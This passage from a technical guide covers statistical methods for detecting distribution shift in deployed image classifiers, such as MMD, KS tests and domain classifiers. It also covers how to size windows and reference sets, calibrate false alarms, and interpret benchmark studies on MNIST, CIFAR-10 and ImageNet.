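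$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(u_i,u_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(v_i,v_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(u_i,v_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last term subtracts twice the average similarity between samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, all three averages estimate the same number, so the result is close to zero.

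A permutation test shows how far from zero the statistic can be by chance. The owner pools all $n+m$ vectors, splits them at random into a reference set and a window of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this $B$ times. If $b$ of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original split did, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

MMD can detect the change from cat–dog to cat–car confusion that the separate KS tests miss. It also suits embeddings. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so with the Bonferroni correction each KS test would have to use a significance level of about 0.00002, whereas MMD needs only one test at 5%.

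Multivariate tests are not generally more powerful, though. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that corrected KS tests did about as well. If a shift affects only a few coordinates, differences in the others can hide it. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) shifted the age column of a 14-column census table. MMD with the default kernel almost never detected the change, while KS tests detected up to 90% of the largest shifts. The same could happen with image embeddings. One remedy is to reduce the embedding's dimension before testing. Roschewitz and colleagues kept only the 32 directions along which the embeddings varied most.

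MMD also needs a lot of computation and memory because it compares every pair of vectors. A reference set of 10,000 and a window of 100 produce a table of about 102 million similarities, which takes about 400 megabytes at four bytes each. A reference set 100 times as large would need about 4 terabytes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore limited MMD to 1,000 reference images.

### A single confidence score with a t-test

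The simplest detector reduces each softmax output $s$ to one number. This can be the top score or the entropy,

$$H(s) = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$$

which is zero when one class has the entire score and largest when all classes score equally. With $\bar a$ and $s_a$ for the mean and standard deviation of this number in the reference set, and $\bar b$ and $s_b$ for those in the window, the t-statistic is

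$$t = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n+s_b^2/m}}$$

At the 5% level and with large samples, the detector raises an alarm when $t$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. It needs no correction for multiple tests, and it stores only the mean, standard deviation and size of the reference set. If top scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a detector with a window of 100 raises an alarm when the average top score moves by about 0.03. The test therefore suits shifts that lower or raise confidence across most images.

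A t-test detects only a change in the mean. Suppose the top scores in the reference set all lie between 0.7 and 0.9 and average 0.8. In the window, half of the images score 0.95 and half score 0.65. The average is still 0.8, so $t$ is zero, although a KS test on the same scores would find a gap of 0.5. An owner can spot this mistake by plotting histograms of the two sets of scores and seeing that they differ even though the p-value is high. Seldon avoids the problem by using a KS test for its uncertainty detector. Neither test would reveal that sevens had become more common if the classifier is equally confident about every digit.

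### A domain classifier for contrast

A domain classifier is a second model that the owner trains to tell source images from deployment images. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the two distributions must differ. Rabanser and colleagues split both samples in half, trained the domain classifier on one half of each and measured its accuracy on the rest. If the two held-out halves are equally large and there is no shift, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with success probability 0.5.

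With 100 reference images and a window of 100, the held-out halves contain 100 images in total, and significance at 5% in a two-sided test requires at least 61 correct answers. With 1,000 images in each sample, 53.2% correct is enough. Equal sample sizes matter because, with 10,000 reference images and a window of 100, a model that always answered "source" would be right 99% of the time without having learned anything.

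The method suits changes in the images that don't show clearly in the outputs. It can also display the images it most confidently assigns to deployment, which helps a person work out what has changed. However, it has to learn from scratch what the change looks like, and it performed badly with 100 or fewer images in the 2018 comparison. Each window also needs a new model. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.base*, the documentation of the library's version, describes a default that trains the domain classifier on 75% of the data and uses only the rest for the test. Cross-validation trains several models and tests each on the data it was not trained on, so every image counts in the test, but this takes more computation.

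A domain classifier that works on images doesn't use the deployed classifier, so it isn't black-box shift detection in the 2018 sense. It would be if it worked on the deployed classifier's softmax outputs.

### Features from large pretrained networks

Some recent work replaces the classifier's outputs with features from a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, mainly because these features are more sensitive to changes that the classifier learned to ignore. Roschewitz and colleagues compared encoders for MMD on medical images. With a window of 250 images, encoders trained without labels detected, on average, 85% of changes in the proportion of women. Encoders trained with labels did worse, and on one chest X-ray dataset they failed to detect a fall from 44% to 25% women even with large windows. An encoder trained without labels on ImageNet photographs also worked well, sometimes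 better than one trained on the relevant type of scan.

The same features are worse at detecting changes in disease prevalence, because they were not trained to separate sick from healthy patients. They detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran both detectors and applied the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. With ten classes, there are eleven tests, each at a significance level of about 0.45%. The permutation test then needs at least 219 random splits. With 100 splits, its smallest possible p-value is about 1%, which is too high to trigger an alarm.

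Newer encoders may do better still. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Both were much better than ImageNet-trained networks at detecting images from unfamiliar classes. On one test with closely related classes, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 17% with DINOv2 and 30% with CLIP. These results concern single images, so they are only indirect evidence for tests on windows.

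A detector built on such features examines the images rather than the classifier's outputs, so it complements a black-box detector but isn't one itself. It may also raise more alarms over changes that don't affect the classifier.

### Kernels that choose themselves

The median rule sets $\sigma$ without regard to where the shift is. Newer tests use the data to choose the kernel, which can make them much more sensitive to small differences. But an owner who tries many kernels and keeps the one that shows the largest difference will find a difference in unshifted data too.

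*DUAL* (2025) avoids this by learning several different kernels on one part of the data and combining their results on the other. The kernels don't depend on the images in the test, so the false-alarm rate stays under control. But the split leaves fewer images for the test. If half of a 100-image window is used for learning, the learned kernels have to improve detection by more than the 50 lost images would have. Roschewitz and colleagues decided against learned kernels because the owner has to train a new one for every window.

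Other methods test on all of the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists three ways to do this: learning the representation from additional data, correcting the p-value for the choice of kernel, and running a fixed collection of kernels with jointly calibrated thresholds. The fixed collection is probably the most practical for continuous monitoring, because it doesn't need extra data or a new network for each window.

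Researchers often try such tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 photographs that another team collected to reproduce the original task. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) uses the pair to compare methods with and without splitting. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) uses it to study the case, typical of deployment, where the reference set is much larger than the window. Detection improved when the test used all the reference images instead of cutting both samples to the same size.

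Computation is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) compares only some of the pairs of images, with every image in the same number of pairs, and replaces the permutations with a formula. On CIFAR-10, there was no evidence that this method had less power than permutations, and false alarms stayed under control.

Any of these tests is black-box if the owner runs it only on the model's outputs, so a learned kernel on softmax outputs is as black-box as a KS test. But in most of the experiments above, the tests ran on images. The gains may not carry over to ten softmax scores, because the classifier has already removed much of the detail that a flexible kernel could use.

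### How large the reference set and the window should be

For a window of 100 images and ten KS tests, the gap needed for an alarm is 0.245 with 100 reference images, 0.182 with 1,000 and 0.174 with 10,000. An infinitely large reference set would lower it only to 0.173. As a rule of thumb, a reference set ten times the size of the window makes the test about 5% less sensitive than an infinite one would, and enlarging the set further helps little.

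The contents of the reference set matter as much as its size. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend images representative of the data on which the owner validated the model. If the model will run at night and at weekends, or on three different scanners, the reference set should include images from those times or scanners in their usual proportions. Otherwise the detector will raise alarms over normal variation in a week's images.

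Some owners update the reference set with recent deployment images to avoid such alarms, but the detector then also stops flagging lasting shifts. In Alibi Detect's example, 25,000 new images triggered an alarm and were then added to the pool from which the library draws its reference set. Another 5,000 images of the same kind triggered no alarm. A scanner's slow degradation could be missed in the same way, so it's safer to keep a fixed reference set as well.

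The owner can choose the window size based on the smallest gap worth detecting. With 10,000 reference images and ten classes, a window of about 310 images puts the threshold at 0.10. A window of that size would detect a true gap of 0.10 only a little over half the time, because the measured gap is often smaller than the true one. A window of about 600 images raises the detection rate to 90% or more.

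However, a large window takes longer to fill. The clinic that reads 1,000 X-rays a week collects 100 images in less than a day but needs more than four days to collect 600. A shift that begins in the middle of a window is also harder to detect. If shifted images alone would produce a gap of 0.25, but only half of a 100-image window is shifted, the gap is about 0.125 and the detector does not raise an alarm. An owner who needs both speed and sensitivity can run a small and a large window together, testing each at half the significance level.

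### Mistakes that cause false alarms

Using the training images as the reference set is a mistake, even though there are so many of them, because a network is usually more confident on the images it was trained on than on new ones from the same source. Alibi Detect demonstrates this with CIFAR-10, using the 50,000 training images as the reference set and the 10,000 test images as the window. At these sizes a gap of 0.019 is enough to trigger an alarm, and the softmax detector raises one. A detector that uses features from an untrained network raises no alarm on the same images, which suggests that the two sets are alike and only the classifier's response to them differs.

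This mistake has three signs: alarms on unshifted windows, p-values that fall as the windows grow, and higher top scores in the reference set. Any other component that learns from data can cause the same problem. Seldon advises training dimension-reduction steps and learned detectors on images outside the reference set.

Correlated images cause false alarms because the tests assume that every image is independent. Suppose a window of 100 video frames covers ten scenes, with ten nearly identical frames from each. The window contains little more information than ten images, but the detector still applies the threshold for 100, which is a gap of 0.174. With ten independent images, a larger gap than that arises by chance about nine times in ten, so almost every window would trigger an alarm. If correlation is the cause, the alarms disappear when the owner keeps only one frame per scene, or draws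 the same number of frames at random from a much longer recording.

Medical images have the same problem when one patient contributes several. A mammography examination usually consists of four images, so Roschewitz and colleagues sampled whole examinations and kept their images together in the permutation test. When the structure of the data is less obvious, *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023) offers a way to check whether similar data points tend to be close together in the order of collection. This check can reveal dependence even if the overall distribution never changes.

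A reference set that is too small lowers the detection rate, as the thresholds above show, and can also cause repeated false alarms. Suppose that 10% of source images are cats, but a reference set of 100 happens to contain 16. A test at the 5% level that compares the share of cats will then raise an alarm whenever an unshifted window of 100 contains seven cats or fewer, which happens about 21% of the time. The test guarantees a 5% false alarm rate only on average over possible reference sets, but the owner reuses one set for every window. Alarms that always point to the same class and stop when the owner draws a new reference set suggest this problem. With 10,000 images, an equally unlucky draw would contain 10.6% cats, which would have little effect on the false alarm rate.

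### Measure the false-alarm rate before trusting an alarm

All of these mistakes raise the false-alarm rate, so the owner can catch most of them with one experiment. The owner sets aside a second pool of source images that are in neither the training data nor the reference set. They then draw many windows from it, with the size and structure planned for deployment, run the complete detector on each, and count the alarms. The experiment should use the same reference set as deployment, because that set may be unrepresentative by chance, and drawing a new one for each window would average out its effect on the false-alarm rate.

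Testing more windows gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, 1,000 independent windows will usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and 200 windows one between 2% and 8%. Rabanser and colleagues included an unshifted case but repeated each setting on only five random splits, which is too few to reveal much. Even a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would raise no alarm in five windows about a third of the time. A small pool of images also limits precision, because windows drawn from it share images and are no longer independent.

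If the rate is too high, the owner should first look for a mistake like those above. If the cause can't be removed, or the rate is far below 5% because the correction is too strict, the owner can set the threshold from the data. For the ten KS tests, the owner records the largest of the ten gaps in each unshifted window and chooses the value that only 5% of windows exceed. This threshold replaces both the formula and the Bonferroni correction, and it accounts for dependence between the scores. The owner should then check it on a fresh set of unshifted windows.

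Roschewitz and colleagues ran such a check with 200 samples per setting. The false-alarm rate was close to 5% for most datasets and detectors, but somewhat higher for the output-based detector on mammograms. They attribute the higher rate to chance differences in small windows with very unequal classes, but a valid test already allows for chance differences. Correlation between images from the same examination seems a more likely cause. Their permutation test for MMD kept the four images of each examination together, whereas a standard KS test treats them as independent.

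Conventional thresholds need the same check. Singh tested the population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, with the industry's usual threshold of 0.2. On unshifted data it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on fewer than two days with 200. The threshold is the same for every window size, but chance differences between histograms are larger in small windows. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for the other tests, but his detailed tables give identical counts with and without it, so they don't support this.

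Tests on randomly drawn windows can still make a detector look better than it is, because real data arrive in order. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) examines detectors that use true labels. When thresholds were set on shuffled data, the detectors had false-alarm rates between 68% and 99% on two real data streams kept in their original order. Dependence between neighbouring records explains part of this, and real changes over time explain much of the rest. Thresholds set on unshuffled data removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect the errors the experimenters had added.

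An owner with a few months of past deployment data should therefore also run the detector on that data in its original order. If it raises many more alarms there than on random windows, the images are correlated or the source distribution already varies from week to week. A reference set that covers the usual variation and a window with fewer images from the same scene or patient may solve the problem. Overlapping windows can cause the opposite error because they make successive tests correlated. According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), ignoring this correlation often produces detectors that raise so few false alarms that they also miss too many real shifts.

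## Test the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10

A calibrated detector has a known false-alarm rate, but we also need to know how often it detects a real shift. Measuring this requires many windows of data in which a shift is known to have occurred. Such windows are rarely available in deployment, so researchers create them from a benchmark.

The experimenter randomly splits one collection of labelled images into three parts. The classifier trains on the first part, and the second is the reference set. Both represent the source. The experimenter alters the third part, for example by adding noise to half of its images, so that it represents the target. The experimenter then draws a window from the altered part, runs the detector and records whether it raises an alarm. Repeating this with windows from the unaltered third part gives the false-alarm rate. Since the labels remain available, the experimenter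 can also measure how much each alteration reduces the classifier's accuracy.

### The 2019 protocol

The comparison by Rabanser and colleagues (NeurIPS 2019) set the pattern for later experiments. From each dataset, they set aside 10,000 random images as the reference set and another 10,000 as the target set, which left 50,000 training images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier for up to 200 passes over the training data.

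They altered the target in six ways:

- **Noise.** They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 to the pixels.
- **Geometric changes.** They rotated images by up to 10, 40 or 90 degrees, and also moved and zoomed them by amounts that grew with the rotation.
- **Adversarial changes.** They used the fast gradient sign method, which works out for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel a small step in that direction.
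- **A removed class.** They deleted 10%, 50% or all of the images of class zero, which is the digit 0 on MNIST and "airplane" on CIFAR-10.
- **A removed class with geometric changes.** They deleted images of class zero as above and also applied medium geometric changes to half of the images.
- **A single class with geometric changes.** They kept only images of class zero and applied medium geometric changes to some of them.

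Noise and geometric changes each came in three strengths, so there were ten types of shift. Alterations to individual images affected 10%, 50% or 100% of them, except in the fifth type, which always altered half. Windows ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because they required heavy computation. Rabanser and colleagues repeated every combination on five random splits and counted how often each detector raised an alarm at the 5% level.

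### Detection rates by method

The table gives the percentage of shifts that each detector caught, averaged over both datasets and all ten types of shift. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 32. The untrained version has random weights.

| What the test compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
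| Hard labels | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall, and they use a classifier the owner already has. Tests on hard labels detected fewer than half as many shifts with 100 images and were the weakest option with 10,000.

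The choice of test mattered about as much as the choice of output. With 100 images, KS tests on the softmax outputs detected 47% of shifts, while MMD on the same outputs detected 35%. With the untrained autoencoder, MMD did better, detecting 43% of shifts compared with 33% for KS. So an owner who replaces either the softmax outputs or the KS tests can't assume the same performance.

The classifier's advantage also shrinks in larger windows. KS tests on raw pixels were 16 percentage points behind tests on the softmax outputs at 1,000 images and seven points behind at 10,000. The untrained autoencoder was only two points behind at 10,000. With 10,000 images, almost any summary of the picture is enough to detect most of the alterations in this experiment.

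### Easy and hard shifts

The averages conceal large differences between types of shift. These are the detection rates of the KS tests on softmax outputs, in per cent:

| Shift | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single class, medium geometric | 67 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Removed class, medium geometric | 13 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Strong geometric | 30 | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium geometric | 30 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
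| Strong noise | 17 | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 13 | 43 | 83 | 90 |
| Weak geometric | 0 | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Removed class | 0 | 7 | 40 | 70 |
| Medium noise | 0 | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Weak noise | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The detector raised an alarm in only three of 30 weak-noise runs (10%), even with 10,000 images. A detector with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would raise three or more alarms in 30 unshifted windows about 19% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the detector responded to the noise. If the noise levels refer to the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which seems likely, the weakest noise typically changes a pixel by less than half a per cent of the range. If a classifier hardly reacts to such noise, a test based on its outputs has nothing to detect, and missing the noise probably does little harm.

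The detection rates for the removed class, 7% at 100 images and 70% at 10,000, are more worrying because Lipton and colleagues proved their theorem for changes in class proportions, and this is such a change. Removing some images of one class leaves the other nine classes as they were, so the outputs change only slightly.

The share of altered images matters as much as the strength of the alteration. With 100 images, the detector caught 25% of shifts when the share was set to 10%, 53% when it was set to 50%, and 64% when it was set to 100%. The 25% is surprisingly high. If only 10% of the images change, the other 90% keep their distribution, so no cumulative curve can move by more than 0.10. The detector needs a gap of about 0.174 to flag a shift in a window of 100 images.

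The two combined shifts explain most of the discrepancy. At every setting, one alters half of the images and the other removes nine classes. They make up 20 of every 100 runs and triggered an alarm in nearly all of them, so they account for about 18 to 20 of the 25 alarms. The other 80 runs produced roughly five to seven alarms, which is barely above the false-alarm rate. With a window of 100, the detector would therefore almost always miss a real shift that affects one image in ten. These counts are approximate because the published tables disagree with one another by a few points.

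The same two shifts raise the overall averages. Without them, the softmax detector's detection rate falls from 47% to about 37% at 100 images, and from 79% to about 75% at 10,000. All these averages depend on which alterations the experimenters chose and how many were drastic, so they are not the probability of detecting a shift in deployment.

### How many runs lie behind each figure

Each rate in the table of shift types comes from two datasets, three settings for the share of images and five random splits, which makes 30 runs. A rate in the table of methods averages over ten types of shift as well, which makes 300. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be as follows:

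| Published rate | Runs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise at 10,000 images, 10% | 30 | 3% to 26% |
| Removed class at 10,000 images, 70% | 30 | 52% to 83% |
| Strong noise at 10,000 images, 100% | 30 | 89% to 100% |
| Softmax outputs at 100 images, 47% | 300 | 41% to 53% |
| Hard labels at 100 images, 22% | 300 | 18% to 27% |

Softmax outputs outperform hard labels by far too much for the difference to be chance. At 10,000 images, softmax outputs lead the untrained autoencoder by two percentage points, or about six runs in 300, which is too few to rank the two methods.

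The runs are not independent, because Rabanser and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only which of the remaining 20,000 images went into the reference set and which into the target. Two random target sets of 10,000 from the same pool share about half their images. Five splits therefore provide less information than five newly collected datasets would, especially for the largest windows. They also don't measure how much the results would vary with a differently trained classifier, although Lipton and colleagues had found that training affects a detector's power considerably.

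Averaging over unlike settings can also hide large differences between them. The 70% for the removed class corresponds to 21 alarms in 30 runs. The detector could have raised an alarm in all 20 runs where half or all of the class was missing, but in only one of the ten runs where a tenth was missing. An owner facing one particular shift would then have a detection rate close to either 100% or the false-alarm rate.

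A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues called the averaging over MNIST and CIFAR-10 "a bit odd" and asked what the intervals in the plots were. According to the published version, they show one standard deviation over the five runs. Its main tables still report averages over the two datasets.

### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, using the same two datasets, ten types of shift, three settings and five splits. They reproduced three of the detectors: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on 32 random combinations of pixels, and MMD. They then applied similar tests to a table of 137.5 million rows at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol.

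Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average, depending on the detector. This is good agreement, because two independent sets of 300 runs would differ by about three points by chance when the detection rate is near 50%. The difference was below one point for MMD at 1,000 images and for raw pixels at 10,000. The rates for the random combinations differed more, by about 14 points at both 10 and 1,000 images. Pullu and colleagues attribute the gap at 10 images to the coarse p-values that a KS test produces with so few images, but they cannot fully explain the gap at 1,000.

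The reproduction supports the 2019 results for detectors that don't use the classifier. It didn't repeat the tests on softmax outputs or hard labels, so it doesn't confirm the 47% and 79% figures or the finding that softmax outputs do best. It suggests that the protocol gives stable results when other people run it.

It also separates the two datasets, and the results support the reviewer's objection. With 1,000 images, all three detectors caught every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. MMD detected the removed class in 60% of runs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. Even small colour photographs make the detectors much less sensitive, which an average over both datasets would hide. MNIST images are simple and alike, so alterations stand out, whereas photographs in one class already differ widely in colour, angle and background.

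The benefit of using the classifier's outputs is clearest on adversarial shifts. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, Pullu and colleagues' KS detectors caught none of these shifts, and MMD caught 7%, or one run in 15. The softmax detector of 2019 caught 83% across both datasets, or 25 runs in 30, so it must have caught at least ten of the 15 on CIFAR-10 even if it caught all 15 on MNIST. This makes sense, because adversarial shifts change the pixels as little as possible while changing the classifier's output as much as possible.

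Pullu and colleagues also ran 60 comparisons without shift. An approximate version of MMD, with a permutation test, had a false-alarm rate consistent with 5% at every window size. Another detector measured the average distance between the two samples along random directions and used a fixed threshold of 0.05. It had an excellent detection rate, but it also raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of the comparisons without shift.

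### MNIST's training and test sets differ

An experiment needs windows that are certainly unshifted as well as shifted ones. Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's official training and test sets and found that they differ, so if one is the reference set, windows drawn from the other are not certain to be unshifted.

They looked at the test images that a domain classifier most confidently told apart from the training images, and noticed that many were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. They then compared the two groups pixel by pixel with KS tests, and the smallest p-value was $2.7\times10^{-10}$, against a Bonferroni threshold of about $6.3\times10^{-5}$ for 784 pixels. They chose the sixes because they already looked unusual, which makes a small p-value more likely, but correcting for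 all ten digits would lower the threshold only tenfold, so the difference is real.

The difference between MNIST's training and test sixes is small. The training set contains about 5,900 sixes and the test set about 960. At those sizes, the p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 between the two cumulative curves for the most affected pixel. With only 100 test sixes, the gap would need to be about 0.23 to trigger an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless to the classifier. It may exist because MNIST's creators took the digits in the two sets from different writers.

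An experimenter who treats the official training/test split as unshifted will count correct alarms as false ones, particularly in large windows. This inflates the measured false-alarm rate and may lead the experimenter to reject a valid detector or raise its threshold unnecessarily. Pooling the images and splitting them again at random solves the problem, and Rabanser and colleagues did this for their main experiments.

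However, the random split is a more favourable control than a deployed detector will ever have. It puts digits by the same writer into both the reference set and the window, whereas next month's images at a clinic will come mostly from new patients. Even two careful samples of the same task can differ in the way the sixes do. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% on random splits, its owner should therefore expect at least that rate in use.

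### How altered images differ from deployment data

A synthetic alteration changes only one known property by a set amount. This makes the results easy to interpret, but it can also create clues that real data lack. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are exactly zero in almost every picture. Even very weak noise pushes about half of them above zero, which produces a gap of about 0.5 between the cumulative curves for those pixels. A KS test on raw pixels can detect such a gap with as few as 50 images, even though a person would see no difference. Real photographs already contain noise, so a little more would not stand out this way. Some of the success of raw pixels in these experiments may come from MNIST's perfectly black background.

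Real shifts can be at least as easy to detect as synthetic ones. A new camera may change sharpness, colour and framing together, and combined shifts were the easiest to detect in the 2019 study. Rabanser and colleagues also tried a less artificial case with COIL-100, a collection of 100 objects photographed from all sides. The source contained views from one half of the rotation and the target views from the other half. Their detectors reported a shift on this split, even though the change of angle did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, and reported none when the views were shuffled.

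The experimenters also drew every window at random, so its images were independent and every window had the same expected share of altered images. A scratched lens or a foggy morning instead affects a run of consecutive images. Some windows then contain almost no altered images while in others almost every image is altered, and the average share matters less than how the altered images cluster. Another NeurIPS reviewer criticized the study by Rabanser and colleagues for leaving out this dependence over time, a limitation they had raised themselves and left to future work.

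Some newer methods make the same simplification. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, propose a detector that receives one observation at a time and ranks it against a fixed reference set. To use it on images, the owner would first reduce each image to a single score by a rule chosen in advance. The guarantee against false alarms holds for a reference set of any size, even though the detector reuses it throughout. But the guarantee assumes that all the unshifted observations are independent draws from one distribution. An experiment on shuffled test images automatically meets this assumption, so it can't show what happens when a real stream violates it.

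Finally, the classes in both datasets are about equally common, and their proportions vary between unshifted windows only by chance. A random window of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images contains about 100 cats, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. In deployment, the class mix may change with the day of the week or the season, which would trigger alarms that never occur in the benchmark. Each class also makes up about a tenth of a benchmark window, so a change that affects only one class can move a cumulative curve ten times as far as a change in the clinic's rare pneumonia cases could.

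### Activation graphs

A classifier's final outputs are only the last step of its computation, and earlier steps may retain more information about an alteration. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, tested this idea against the softmax detector. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a layer in which every input connects to every output. For a given image, multiply the weight of each connection by the activation that enters it. The resulting table of numbers is the image's activation graph.
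2. Average the activation graphs of up to 1,000 training images from each class, which gives ten average graphs.
3. For each new image, measure the distance from its graph to each of the ten averages.
4. Run one KS test on each of the ten distances, with the Bonferroni correction.

The graph for a clear image of a seven is close to the average graph for sevens. If noise disturbs the activations, the distance may grow even though the classifier still predicts "seven" with high confidence. The statistical test is the same as for softmax outputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the test's input. The method needs the network's weights and activations, so the clinic that buys its classifier as an online service could not use it.

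Arnal and colleagues applied noise, blur and geometric changes at six strengths, from I to VI. For each setting, they drew 1,500 pairs of samples from the clean and altered test images, whereas the 2019 study had five runs. The table shows detection rates in per cent at strength IV. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and share altered | Alteration | Softmax, 100 images | Graphs, 100 images | Softmax, 1,000 images | Graphs, 1,000 images |
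|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half | Noise | 17.6 | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, half | Blur | 0.3 | 63.1 | 44.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, half | Noise | 29.9 | 81.1 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, half | Blur | 13.9 | 49.7 | 99.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, half | Geometric | 6.7 | 16.1 | 53.1 | 99.9 |
| Imagenette, all | Blur | 4.5 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 100 |
| Imagenette, all | Geometric | 3.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 98.3 |

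On CIFAR-10 with noise, activation graphs raised the detection rate for samples of 100 images from 29.9% to 81.1%, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points. That margin covers only the random choice of images. All samples came from one altered test set and were tested on one trained network, which had a modest 81% accuracy on clean images, so the difference might be larger or smaller with another network.

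The MNIST comparison is somewhat unfair to the softmax detector. For the weaker alterations at 100 images, it raised an alarm in 0.0% or 0.1% of samples. A test with a false-alarm rate near 5% would normally raise more alarms than that by chance, so the detector's actual false-alarm rate on MNIST was probably far lower. The activation graphs raised alarms in between about 4% and 10% of samples for the weakest alterations. Part of their advantage may therefore come from a less strict threshold in practice, although Arnal and colleagues report that both detectors stayed below 5% without a shift. Setting both thresholds from unshifted windows would show whether it does. On CIFAR-10 the two detectors had more similar rates for the weakest shifts, so the activation graphs' advantage there is more convincing.

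Activation graphs do not always detect shifts better than softmax outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, graphs from the last layer detected 44.9% of shifts on average, compared with 46.2% for softmax outputs. Graphs from two layers earlier detected 53.7%, which is consistent with the idea that the last steps of the network discard information. For label shift, Arnal and colleagues found no improvement over softmax outputs, since the outputs already summarise what the network has learned about the classes. Testing both sets of ten numbers together also helped little, which they attribute to the stricter correction for twenty tests.

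The average detection rate also depends heavily on which shifts are tested. Across all of Arnal and colleagues' settings, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 24.7% of shifts at 100 images and 59.2% at 1,000, compared with 47% and 70% for the same type of detector in the 2019 study. Arnal and colleagues chose shifts that ranged from almost undetectable to very easy to detect, so the lower average does not mean that their detector was worse.

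Imagenette is the most informative of their datasets for anyone with larger images, because it combines ImageNet photographs with only ten classes. The classifier was a pretrained ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 99.2%. Even when every image in a window of 100 had the strongest alteration, the softmax detector raised an alarm in only 4.6% to 5.3% of samples, about as often as it might without a shift. With 1,000 images it detected 33.5% of the strongest noise shifts, 46.8% of the blur shifts and 15.5% of the geometric ones. Activation graphs detected nearly all of the blur and geometric shifts at that size. (Their published rates for noise at strengths IV and VI are identical for all seven window sizes, so one row is probably a copying error.)

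The alterations thus left a clear trace inside the network but barely affected its outputs. The number of classes can't be the reason, because CIFAR-10 also has ten. The larger images might explain the difference, or the pretrained network might be less sensitive to noise and blur than the weaker one on CIFAR-10. The alterations may also have been milder, since Arnal and colleagues set the strengths separately for each dataset. Telling these explanations apart would require comparable alterations and similarly trained networks at both image sizes.

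## Repeat the test on ImageNet

Bar-Shalom and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) tested detectors on all thousand classes of ImageNet, not just the ten in Imagenette. They wanted to know whether KS tests on softmax outputs still detect shifts at that scale, and whether their own faster detector could do better.

They used ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, which the networks had not trained on, as the source. They split it randomly 15 times, each time using 49,000 images as the reference set and drawing the test windows from the other 1,000. Windows held 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 images, so the largest used every test image.

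The ImageNet test uses three pretrained networks from timm, an open-source library of image models. ResNet50 classifies 80.4% of the unaltered images correctly. ViT-T, a very small transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, classifies 75.5% correctly, and MobileNetV3-S, a small network designed for phones, classifies 65.2% correctly.

Sixteen of the 18 shifts altered the test images. The adversarial ones used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which here repeats a similar step ten times. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost, from the mildest to the strongest version:

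| Alteration | Versions | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 4–21 | 3–21 | 3–17 |
| PGD | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Random noise | 4 | 1–34 | 2–51 | 4–75 |
| Zooming out | 3 | 2–15 | 4–28 | 3–29 |
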